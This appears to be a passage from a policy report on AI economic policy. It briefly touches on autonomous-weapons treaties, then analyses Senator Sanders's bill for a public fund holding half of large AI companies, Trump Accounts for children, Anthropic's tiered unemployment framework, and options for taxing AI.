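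The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. The mine ban still influenced some states outside it by making mines disreputable and nearly ending the legal trade in them. The United States exported no anti-personnel mines for about three decades, but in 2024 it gave some to Ukraine, where Russia had laid mines on a huge scale. By early 2026, five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia had left the treaty. The ban changed the behaviour of states that had little need for mines, but it lost members when a threat made mines seem useful again.

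A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect on the great powers than the ban on mines. The leading armies think they will need this new technology, whereas rich armies could mostly do without mines, which are cheap and old. Breaches may also leave no trace, while a mine in the ground is obvious evidence. The treaty would be more useful against the spread of autonomous weapons, because its members could refuse to sell parts, software or finished drones to countries and armed groups that can't build their own. That would work only if major producers of the parts joined.

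The General Assembly could also launch negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Panama has suggested exploring article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. Of the 128 parties, 70 already say they want to negotiate. But the conference would probably still decide by consensus, so a majority could force a meeting and still not get a treaty.

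South Africa and India both warn that parallel talks would deepen the divisions, and it makes sense to use the two years the parties have just agreed. The Stop Killer Robots (2026) briefing from August described a broad range of states as ready to negotiate on the existing text. These states could meanwhile draft their own short treaty, built around the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. If consensus failed again in 2028, they could open it for signature within months. Until then, the prospect of a separate treaty might make the objectors more willing to compromise.

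## The Sanders bill: a public fund holding half of the large AI companies

On 18 June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would transfer half the shares in the large AI companies to a sovereign wealth fund. Such a fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or dividends to citizens. The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash.

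### Which companies would pay

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The test ignores profit, so a company that loses money would still owe the tax. Four kinds of business count:

- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold;
- data centres that run AI at scale, or that draw over 20 megawatts and have very dense or liquid-cooled servers;
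- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI;
- robots that use AI for commercial or industrial work.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. A maker of warehouse robots could also owe half its shares, even if it had never trained a large model.

The tax also starts all at once. Suppose a robot maker worth $2 billion has receipts of $199 million. Accepting one more $2 million order would cost its owners $1 billion, so the company would probably turn the order down. A rate that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this.

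### Half of the company, or a third

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office describes a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock. The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all shares immediately after the payment, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the fund. Someone who owned 10% of the company before would own 5% afterwards. If the tax were instead 50% of the existing shares, the company would issue only 50 new ones, and the fund would own a third of the company.

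The company must issue new shares of every class in proportion, including any special shares that give founders extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would keep 30%, and the fund would have 50%.

"One-time" is also misleading, because whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. For example, a company that gave an engineer 1,000 shares would have to issue another 1,000 to the fund.

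### Splitting mixed companies

A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the fund would take half of only the AI business. The two businesses could not share directors or officers, lend to each other or form joint ventures.

Ninety days is far too short to separate AI from the rest of a company's business. AT&T, once America's telephone monopoly, agreed in January 1982 to break itself up and didn't finish until January 1984. Google would first have to work out whether its search engine, which uses its Gemini models to write answers, is an AI business. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998.

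The bill also prohibits any entity with another line of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this would force out SoftBank, the Japanese group that owns about 13% of OpenAI. The bill should limit the ban to controlling owners, which is probably what Sanders intended.

### What the commission could do with its votes

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. The Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts may not uphold that limit, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

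The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a shareholder majority. It could also usually win votes, since many private shareholders don't vote.

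The fund could therefore do much of what the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department do by emergency order. It could press a company to hold back a model without needing a hearing or a finding of catastrophic risk, and without a 45-day limit. But the bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This antitrust rule is sensible in most cases, though it would probably prevent the commission from slowing all the leading developers at once. Common ownership would be most useful for that, since no company wants to slow down alone. An exception for safety measures would let the commission do it.

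### How much people would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the covered AI businesses are worth $14 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. That is about $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

| | Fund's value | 5% payout | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
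| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Share values halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| The fund gets a third of each company, not half | $4.7 trillion | $233 billion | $686 |
| The fund holds half of OpenAI and Anthropic only | $1.4 trillion | $69 billion | $202 |

The bill covers so many companies because the payment would be about $200 without the chipmakers and data centres, as the last row shows. That row uses valuations from the news site Arab48, which reported in November that a funding round had valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion OpenAI had sought. The site also reported that some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value at its planned stock market listing from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

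AI-related shares can fall quickly. The US government bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value rose to $61 billion, then fell by about a third within weeks. The bill averages the fund's value over one year, compared with five years for Alaska's fund, so a crash would soon reduce the payments.

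In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders said the public wouldn't lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if a bust halved the payments, families who had come to rely on $1,029 would get $515, quite possibly during a recession.

Finding the cash would be harder still. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. Since a company pays dividends to all its shareholders, the covered companies would have to pay $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

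The bill says only that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the commission might be free to sell by choice, although Roll Call and Axios both report that the fund could not sell. If the commission covered every payout by selling shares, the fund's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

The bill does not guarantee anyone a payment. Congress would have to approve the spending, and the bill lists health care, education and housing as other uses for the same money.

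Axios also asks whether the tax would hurt the people it is meant to help, by diluting the shares in their pensions. A saver with $30,000 in covered companies through a retirement account would lose $15,000 to the tax. One person's payments would take almost 15 years to make up that loss, while a family of four would recover it in under four years. Most people would do better than this saver, because the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares held by households.

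### How Alaska's and Norway's funds differ

Sanders points to Alaska and Norway as models. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes Alaska's fund, which has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. Norway's much larger fund pays for public services.

| | Sanders's fund | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's fund |
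| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | New shares that AI companies must issue | State oil revenue | State oil and gas revenue |
| Size | $7 trillion (estimate) | $91 billion | $2.3 trillion |
| Value per resident | About $21,000 | About $120,000 | About $410,000 |
| Investments | AI companies only | Many industries and countries | Many industries, all outside Norway |
| Control | Half the votes and seats on boards | Small stakes | At most 10% of a public company |
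| Payout | 5% a year, for payments and services | State budget and a dividend, $1,200 in 2026 | Government budget |

Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* gives the size of Norway's fund, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the fund's 10% limit.

Alaska and Norway had a claim on the oil before they set up their funds, whereas AI companies' shares belong to private investors. The bill bases the public's claim to those shares on the argument that AI is a "public resource" because companies built it from humanity's books, code and conversations.

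The two oil funds also spread their money across thousands of investments, so they no longer depend on oil. Sanders's fund would keep all its money in one industry. A reasonable argument for this is that if AI companies replaced workers and kept the gains, the payments would rise as wages fell. But if competition from free open-weight models drove down the price of AI, workers could lose their jobs while AI shares also did badly.

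A common worry about such payments is that people will stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, while others found jobs because Alaskans spent their dividends locally. The result is reassuring about Sanders's first payments, which would be about the same size as Alaska's, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

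### Whether the tax is constitutional

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. He cites a Supreme Court case in which New York had to compensate a landlord for a cable box on her roof. He also stresses that the plan, unlike an ordinary tax, aims to take control of the companies.

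Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones rather than confiscating them. They add that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax paid in oyster shells. The dilution argument is weak, because doubling the number of shares reduces an owner's stake by as much as taking half of their shares would. A more persuasive reply is that every tax takes value without compensation, and that Congress has a broad power to tax.

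Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the hardest question is whether shares, like money, are interchangeable enough to count as a tax payment. No court has decided this even for publicly traded stock, and OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Letting companies pay the same amount in cash would make the levy look much more like a tax, but Sanders would lose the boardroom votes he wants.

A second challenge is that the levy may be a "direct tax". Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, explain that the Constitution requires each state's share of such a tax to match its share of the population. A state with 1% of Americans would have to supply 1% of the revenue, or $70 billion here, even if it had no AI companies, which would be unworkable. The bill calls the levy an excise tax, which is exempt from the rule, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz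 concede that its economic effect resembles that of a property tax. Brooks and Gamage say there is real uncertainty about how the Supreme Court would rule on wealth taxes. Congress would be unwise to commit the money before the courts decide.

### Less investment, and companies moving abroad

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that the tax would reduce investment but think AI is lucrative enough to withstand it. Their article did not propose a rate, but according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*, it described the ideal rate as one that would only "minimally" crowd out private investment. A 50% rate seems unlikely to meet that standard.

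The rule on later share issues would probably do the most damage. Suppose a covered company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The fund gets the same number of shares for free, so it ends up with half of the data centre's value. The existing private owners gain only if the data centre is worth more than $20 billion. A company that built it out of profits wouldn't have this problem, because the fund would bear half of the cost too. But OpenAI and Anthropic lose money and depend on outside investors. OpenAI alone secured commitments of $122 billion in March.

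Congress could remove most of this penalty by letting the fund's stake shrink like other shareholders' stakes when a company sells new shares at the market price. If new investors bought 1% of a company, the fund's stake would fall from 50% to 49.5%. Sanders may not mind some loss of investment, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

The Center Square reports that policy analysts warn the tax would drive companies offshore. The bill would still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it still did significant business there. It would make an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country.

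These rules would stop a company from escaping by changing its registered address. They probably wouldn't stop a foreign company from buying an American developer for cash and running it from abroad, or founders from starting their next company in London. Data centres and research teams are harder to move, so any move abroad would probably be gradual.

### A regulator that owns the companies

A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it suspended a model. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute made this objection to the administration's shareholdings, comparing the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, in the left-leaning New Republic, welcomes the bill as a start but raises the concern that the public would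 own a "profitable, but toxic, asset".

If a suspension cut the fund's value by 2%, each American would lose about $21 a year. Few voters would notice that, but officials who relied on the fund to pay for health care would notice a $7 billion gap. Norway mostly avoids the conflict because its fund owns small stakes in foreign companies, which other governments regulate.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that owners get information directly and can prevent harm, while regulators tend to react to it. That is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the financial temptation. Somin warns of political control and tells progressives not to create powers they wouldn't want Trump to have. The limits on party membership and removal offer some protection, but if the president's party controlled both chambers, it would also write the lists of candidates.

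### Smaller public stakes

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) explains that the fund would start with donated company shares, and that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. That stake would be worth about $63 billion at OpenAI's November valuation, and paying out 5% of its value each year would give each American roughly $9 a year. A donation avoids the constitutional problem, but the company decides how much to give and may expect gentler regulation in return.

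The Trump administration has talked about negotiating stakes modeled on its Intel deal, in which it paid for 9.9% of the company and took no board seat. When TIME asked Trump about similar investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

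TAG24 cites a Semafor report that officials disagree about what to do with any AI shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put them into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. The choice matters because, as Schena points out, income from the government's current holdings has no assigned purpose. No rule would direct it to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

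CBS reports that Trump has also raised the idea of buying a stake in Nvidia. On 23 November he said he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The worry is justified, because the government decides which chips Nvidia may export and so would often know in advance what would move the share price.

Liam Byrne, a British Labour member of parliament who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a company create value. Britain can trade access to the electricity grid, since 315 planned data centres have applied for connections and Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. Unlike Sanders, Byrne wants AI to spread faster, and he thinks people will resist it if they see no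 benefit.

He would build on Britain's Sovereign AI programme, which has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A 5% payout on that sum would be about 36 pence per person, so the fund would have to grow enormously to pay a noticeable dividend. This kind of bargain is fairer to existing shareholders than a compulsory transfer, because the company gets something for its shares. But it raises money only from companies that need the government's help.

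### Polls and prospects

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked Americans about a bill requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% when the question attributed the bill to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Sanders, though a gap that small could be partly chance. When the question didn't name him, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the bill, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

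These figures probably overstate firm support. Of the 69% who supported the unnamed senator's bill, more than two-thirds did so only "somewhat". The question mentioned no costs and did not offer "don't know" as an answer. When the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion.

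Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a separate poll of 1,000 adults, let people pick from seven policies. Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend came first, with 40%. That option didn't mention shares or public control, so the result is better evidence of support for sharing the money than for Sanders's design.

Sanders wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company and control its decisions, while the administration has discussed small stakes without votes on the board. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that public co-ownership of AI now has bipartisan consensus. Sanders's bill lapses in January, and if he reintroduced it, it would face the same filibuster and veto as the FRONTIER Act.

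## Capital accounts for citizens and the taxes that could pay for them

Sanders's fund would own AI shares on the public's behalf, and Congress would decide each year how to spend the income. A capital account instead gives each person investments in their own name, initially funded with public or donated money. The United States launched such accounts for children on 4 July 2026. Anthropic wants Congress to extend them to adults and fund them partly with shares in AI companies, but it has not said which taxes, if any, should pay for the rest.

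### The accounts that children already have

Congress created Trump Accounts in its 2025 tax law. Any child with a Social Security number who will be under 18 at the end of the year can have one. The government adds $1,000 if the child is a US citizen born from 2025 through 2028. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Trump accounts’ of $1,000 now available for babies* cites an estimate that the programme will cost $17 billion through 2028.

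Until the year its owner turns 18, an account can by law hold only funds that track the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American shares, according to the IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026). The funds can't charge more than 0.1% a year or borrow to magnify their returns. They also can't track a single industry, which rules out a fund made up only of AI companies. But the S&P 500 includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so the children already have a good deal of money in AI.

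Families, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. According to the IRS, gifts from governments and charities don't count towards that limit.

Nobody can normally take money out before the year the child turns 18. After that, the account follows the rules for an ordinary individual retirement account, and the owner can spend the money on anything. Withdrawals before the age of 59½ usually carry a 10% penalty on top of income tax, but there are exceptions to the penalty for approved purposes, such as tuition or a first home. Several news reports wrongly say that the owner can spend the money only on those purposes.

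Few families signed up for Trump Accounts at first. Before October, the Treasury had processed about 5.6 million forms, though 73.4 million children were eligible (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). On 1 October it automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million other children. A parent still has to claim the account through an app and, according to Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts*, must also request the $1,000.

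By early October the government had paid out $1.3 billion in seed money, enough for 1.3 million children. Roughly 6.3 million babies had been born in the United States since the start of 2025, so about four in five didn't have the money yet. Jin Huang of Washington University in St. Louis, whose research centre campaigned for automatic enrolment, told the Los Angeles Times (*Trump Accounts*, 2026) that each extra step lowers participation and that low-income families face particular barriers. The government already has the records it needs to identify nearly all of these babies, so Congress could let the Treasury pay the $1,000 without a request.

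By late November, total deposits had passed $9 billion, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. That is about $130 per child.

### Donated shares in single companies

On 30 September the Treasury made an exception to the index-fund rule. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Temporary Regulations On Trump Accounts And Contributions* explains that a charity or government can now give shares in a listed American company to a group of at least 5,000 children, chosen by birth year and place. The accounts must generally hold the shares for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. Families can't reject the shares, according to PBS News' *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions* (2026).

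SpaceX and Elon Musk have since promised two SpaceX shares to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI, so millions of children could soon own a small piece of a frontier AI developer. At October's price of roughly $160 a share, the gift would be worth about $320 per child, but a child whose parents never claim the account would get nothing.

*Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) warns about the risk of concentrating children's savings in one company. The two donated SpaceX shares would be about a quarter of the account for a baby with the $1,000 seed, and might be all of it for a teenager who gets no seed. The rules are also inconsistent, because they allow a gift of one AI company's shares but not a fund that spreads the money across fifty AI companies. Congress could fix this by allowing a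 broad AI fund for donated money.

Taxpayers bear part of the cost of these gifts. A founder first gives the shares to a charity, such as a private foundation. Lake (2026), in *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*, explains that the founder pays no tax on the shares' rise in value and can generally deduct their full market price from taxable income. The deduction is limited to 20% of income each year, which matters for founders whose fortunes far exceed their incomes.

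Anthropic's shares became eligible when the company listed on the stock market in November, but OpenAI is still private, so its shares are not eligible. CNA's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* cites a single unnamed source for the Anthropic co-founder's plan. It presents the gift as part of the company's effort to repair its relations with the administration.

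The company itself has promised much more, though not to these accounts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be $75 billion, or about $1,070 for each of 70 million children. The company says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations" but doesn't promise any. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, so the public would have no right to the money.

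### Anthropic's three tiers

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework, which matches policies to three levels of unemployment.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | About 5% | About 10% | Above historical peaks |
| Main proposal | Capital accounts for everyone | Longer and more reliable unemployment insurance | Lasting income support |
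| Other measures | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain staff | Help for the worst-hit industries, basic payments for people who have used up their benefits | Possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or much larger accounts |
| New taxes named | None | None | Candidates only: capital gains, consumption, or AI use measured by tokens, compute or revenue |

The plan would make the children's accounts permanent, then extend them to young adults starting work and people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and later to all working-age adults. Owners could withdraw money to retrain, move house or earn a qualification. The accounts could also receive shares in AI companies, which the September rules now partly allow for children's accounts.

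Anthropic says the accounts must start before job losses are visible, but it names new taxes only for the third tier, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. Until the third tier is reached, the money would have to come from existing taxes, borrowing or donated shares. A $1,000 deposit for each of about 210 million working-age adults would cost $210 billion.

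Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) placed AI taxes earlier, listing taxes on tokens and computing power among ideas for a moderate scenario with measurable wage declines and job losses. The company stressed that these were ideas to study, not its positions, so placing the taxes later doesn't break a promise. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in delaying them, though it says it is willing to pay its fair share and acknowledged in 2025 that token taxes would reduce its revenue. Accounts that hold AI shares would also give millions of voters a reason to want AI companies to prosper.

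Congress could address the timing problem by passing the tax now at a rate of zero and having the rate rise automatically when the job market worsens. Companies would have time to build the accounting systems, and Congress wouldn't have to write a tax law in the middle of a crisis.

### What compounding can do in five years

If $1,000 grows at 5% a year after inflation, it becomes

1,000 × 1.05^18 ≈ $2,407

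by the time a baby turns 18. After five years it is worth only $1,276. A customer service worker who got an account in 2027 and lost her job in 2032 would have earned $276 in today's money from five years of investment.

Suppose a worker needs $30,000 to live for a year while she retrains. The government would have to put about $23,500 into her account in 2027. Doing the same for every working-age adult would cost about $4.9 trillion, roughly 70% of annual federal spending. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts are "slow-compounding" and can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

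Official projections overstate how much the accounts will be worth. The government's calculator projects that $1,000 will grow to $243,000 by age 55. As Tronco points out, that assumes the S&P 500 returns more than 10% a year for 55 years without interruption. The figure also ignores inflation. At 5% real growth, the same deposit would be worth about $14,600 in today's money.

### What the jobs data mean for an unemployment trigger

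The clearest signs of harm so far are among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.

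It is less clear that AI is the cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other causes, such as a weak economy, were at least partly responsible. The American gap is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show that AI will cause mass unemployment.

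A loss on this scale would hardly move the national unemployment rate, which Anthropic uses as its main trigger. Suppose 3 million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the most exposed jobs, and 19% of those jobs, or 570,000, disappear. Even if none of the people affected found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, because the American labour force is about 170 million. Those who gave up looking or went back to university wouldn't count as unemployed.

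New graduates also usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because they haven't worked long enough to qualify. Anthropic's framework includes a payment for people who can't find a first job, but only in the second tier. So the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest would get little cash until about 17 million people were out of work.

The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether AI or an ordinary recession is putting people out of work. It reached 10% in October 2009 because of a financial crisis. Longer unemployment insurance would have been the right response then too, but a new tax on computing would have made little sense.

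The third trigger is too vague to write into law. The highest monthly unemployment rate since modern records began is 14.8%, in April 2020, while economists put the 1933 rate at about 25%, a difference of about 17 million people. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, participation in the workforce and labour's share of national income. A better trigger would combine these measures and add the employment rate of young people in jobs exposed to AI, compared with others of the same age.

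### What a government could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, and automation, along with general reforms. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research group, doesn't recommend one approach. He argues that AI now contributes little to public budgets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

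About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. American law taxes capital more lightly, so if AI moved income from wages to profits, the government would collect less just as more people needed help.

| Tax base | Who pays first | What the tax discourages | How people could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | AI companies and their customers | Using AI, especially for long tasks | Run an open-weight model on private servers |
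| Compute | Data centre operators and chip buyers | Building data centres, training models | Build abroad |
| AI revenue | Companies that sell AI | Selling AI as a separate product | Bundle it with other software, or build it in-house |
| Windfall profits | Highly profitable companies | Risky investment, if the law sets "normal" profit too low | Move profits to low-tax countries |
| Capital gains | Investors who sell shares | Selling | Hold the shares until death, borrow against them or donate them |
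| Consumption | Shoppers | Work, slightly, because wages buy less | Buy abroad or pay in cash |

A token tax charges for each unit of text or data that a model processes or produces. It would raise money even from companies that make losses, and hosted services already count tokens to bill their customers. But tokens vary widely in value. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73 million tokens, so a tax of $1 per million tokens would have added $73, or 43%, to its cost. For a top model priced at $25 per million tokens, the same tax would add only 4%. Companies could also redesign their systems so that each token carries more text. Taxing a percentage of the price would avoid both problems, but that would be a tax on AI revenue.

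Taxing AI revenue is simpler but misses some of the most important uses. If a bank builds its own model and replaces 5,000 clerks with it, the bank has no AI revenue to tax. If Google adds AI to its search engine, someone has to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. A revenue tax can also apply to the same work twice, once when a developer sells access to its model and again when a start-up sells a product built on it.

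In principle, a windfall tax does the least damage to investment, because it takes only profits above a normal return. Today it would miss the leading AI developers, which have no profits, and fall mainly on companies such as Nvidia. The revenue would also be hard to predict. The American windfall tax on oil in the 1980s was forecast to raise $393 billion but raised only about $80 billion, largely because oil prices fell.

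A capital gains tax reaches the people who have gained most from AI, but only when they sell. In the United States, the taxable gain disappears when the owner dies. The new rules on donated stock give founders another way to avoid the tax.

A consumption tax has the broadest base. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so a 1% tax on half of that would raise about $105 billion. Nearly every other rich country already taxes consumption through a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production. The main drawback of a consumption tax is that it takes a larger share of poorer people's income, because they spend more of what they earn. The government could fix that by returning the money in equal payments, since a rich household would pay more tax than a poor one but receive the same amount back.

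Polls suggest that taxing AI would be popular. Ramzanali cites one in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. People tend to support taxes they expect someone else to pay, so support might fall if the taxes raised the price of their own AI subscriptions.

### Tokens first, computing power later

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that the best tax base depends on who consumes the economy's output. As Anthropic's 2025 article summarises their argument, a token tax might work well while people are the main consumers, even if AI does much of the work. If AI systems come to use most of the economy's resources, taxing computing hardware might be better.

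A consumption tax would raise a smaller share of output if AI led to a much larger share being invested. In a hypothetical economy that produces $100, people consume $80 and companies invest $20. A 10% tax on consumption raises $8, or 8% of output, without taxing investment. If AI raises output to $1,000, but $900 of it goes into chips and data centres that AI systems use to build still more of them, the same tax raises only $10, or 1% of output. A 2% tax on the chips and data centres would raise $18.

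The hardware tax would slow growth because it takes money from investment, which is a good reason not to start with it. Korinek and Lockwood accept slower growth in the later stage because there may be little else left to tax by then.

Their token tax applies to tokens sold to end users. Taxing the software a hospital uses to schedule operations would raise the cost of providing health care, as a tax on hospital beds would. Exempting business use would avoid this but leave out a large part of the market, which makes their token tax a narrow consumption tax. A value-added tax would probably be better for a government that could pass one, though a tax on AI may be easier to get through Congress.

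### What a 10% tax would buy

If AI companies had $200 billion a year in taxable American revenue, a 10% tax on it would raise $20 billion a year, assuming sales didn't fall.

| Who shares the $20 billion | Number of people | Amount each, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newborns | 3.6 million | $5,556 |
| Unemployed people, at 5% unemployment | 8.5 million | $2,353 |
| All children | 70 million | $286 |
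| Working-age adults | 210 million | $95 |

At 5% real growth, a newborn's $5,556 would become about $13,400 by age 18, enough for a year or so at many public universities. Continuing the current $1,000 deposit for every baby born after 2028 would require a tax of only 1.8%.

For adults, $95 is a small amount, less than most full-time workers earn in a day. Even if the government took all $200 billion of the industry's revenue in this example, each working-age adult would get about $950. A basic income of $1,000 a month for them would cost $2.5 trillion a year, more than 12 times that revenue. Taxes on AI companies alone can't replace lost wages unless the industry becomes many times larger. It might grow that much if AI replaces a large share of workers, but the tax would raise little in the early years, when the first people lose their jobs.

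Dividing $20 billion among unemployed people would give each of them about 25 times as much as dividing it among all adults. That is a strong argument for spending early revenue on people who have lost their jobs rather than on accounts for everyone.

### Selling early

People with no savings are the most likely to sell their investments early, so giving everyone the same amount in shares can end up doing more for people who need it less. Suppose two 25-year-olds each get $1,000 in shares. One loses her job and sells within the year, while the other keeps his until he is 60, when they are worth about $5,500 in today's money.

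In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, often to managers and investors who knew more about what the shares were worth.

But selling isn't always a mistake. For someone about to lose her home, $1,000 now may be worth more than $5,500 in 35 years. A strict lock would prevent bad sales, but it would also make the account useless in a layoff. Anthropic's proposal to allow withdrawals for retraining and relocation is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves out rent and food, which newly unemployed people often need to pay for first. Congress could add a penalty-free monthly withdrawal for anyone receiving unemployment benefits.

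Family contributions create a much larger gap. At 5% real growth, a child whose parents pay in $5,000 every year for 18 years would have about $141,000 on top of the $2,400 from the government's deposit, while a child whose parents can't add anything would have only the $2,400. Critics quoted in Scripps News' *'Trump accounts' will bring financial literacy for millions, Treasury Secretary says* argue that the accounts will therefore widen the wealth gap.

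Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that 86% of the first 6 million accounts belonged to families earning less than $200,000. This is weak evidence that the accounts help poorer families, because about the same share of all American households earn less than that. The donation from Michael and Susan Dell is somewhat better targeted, because it provides $250 each for children aged 10 and under only in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000.

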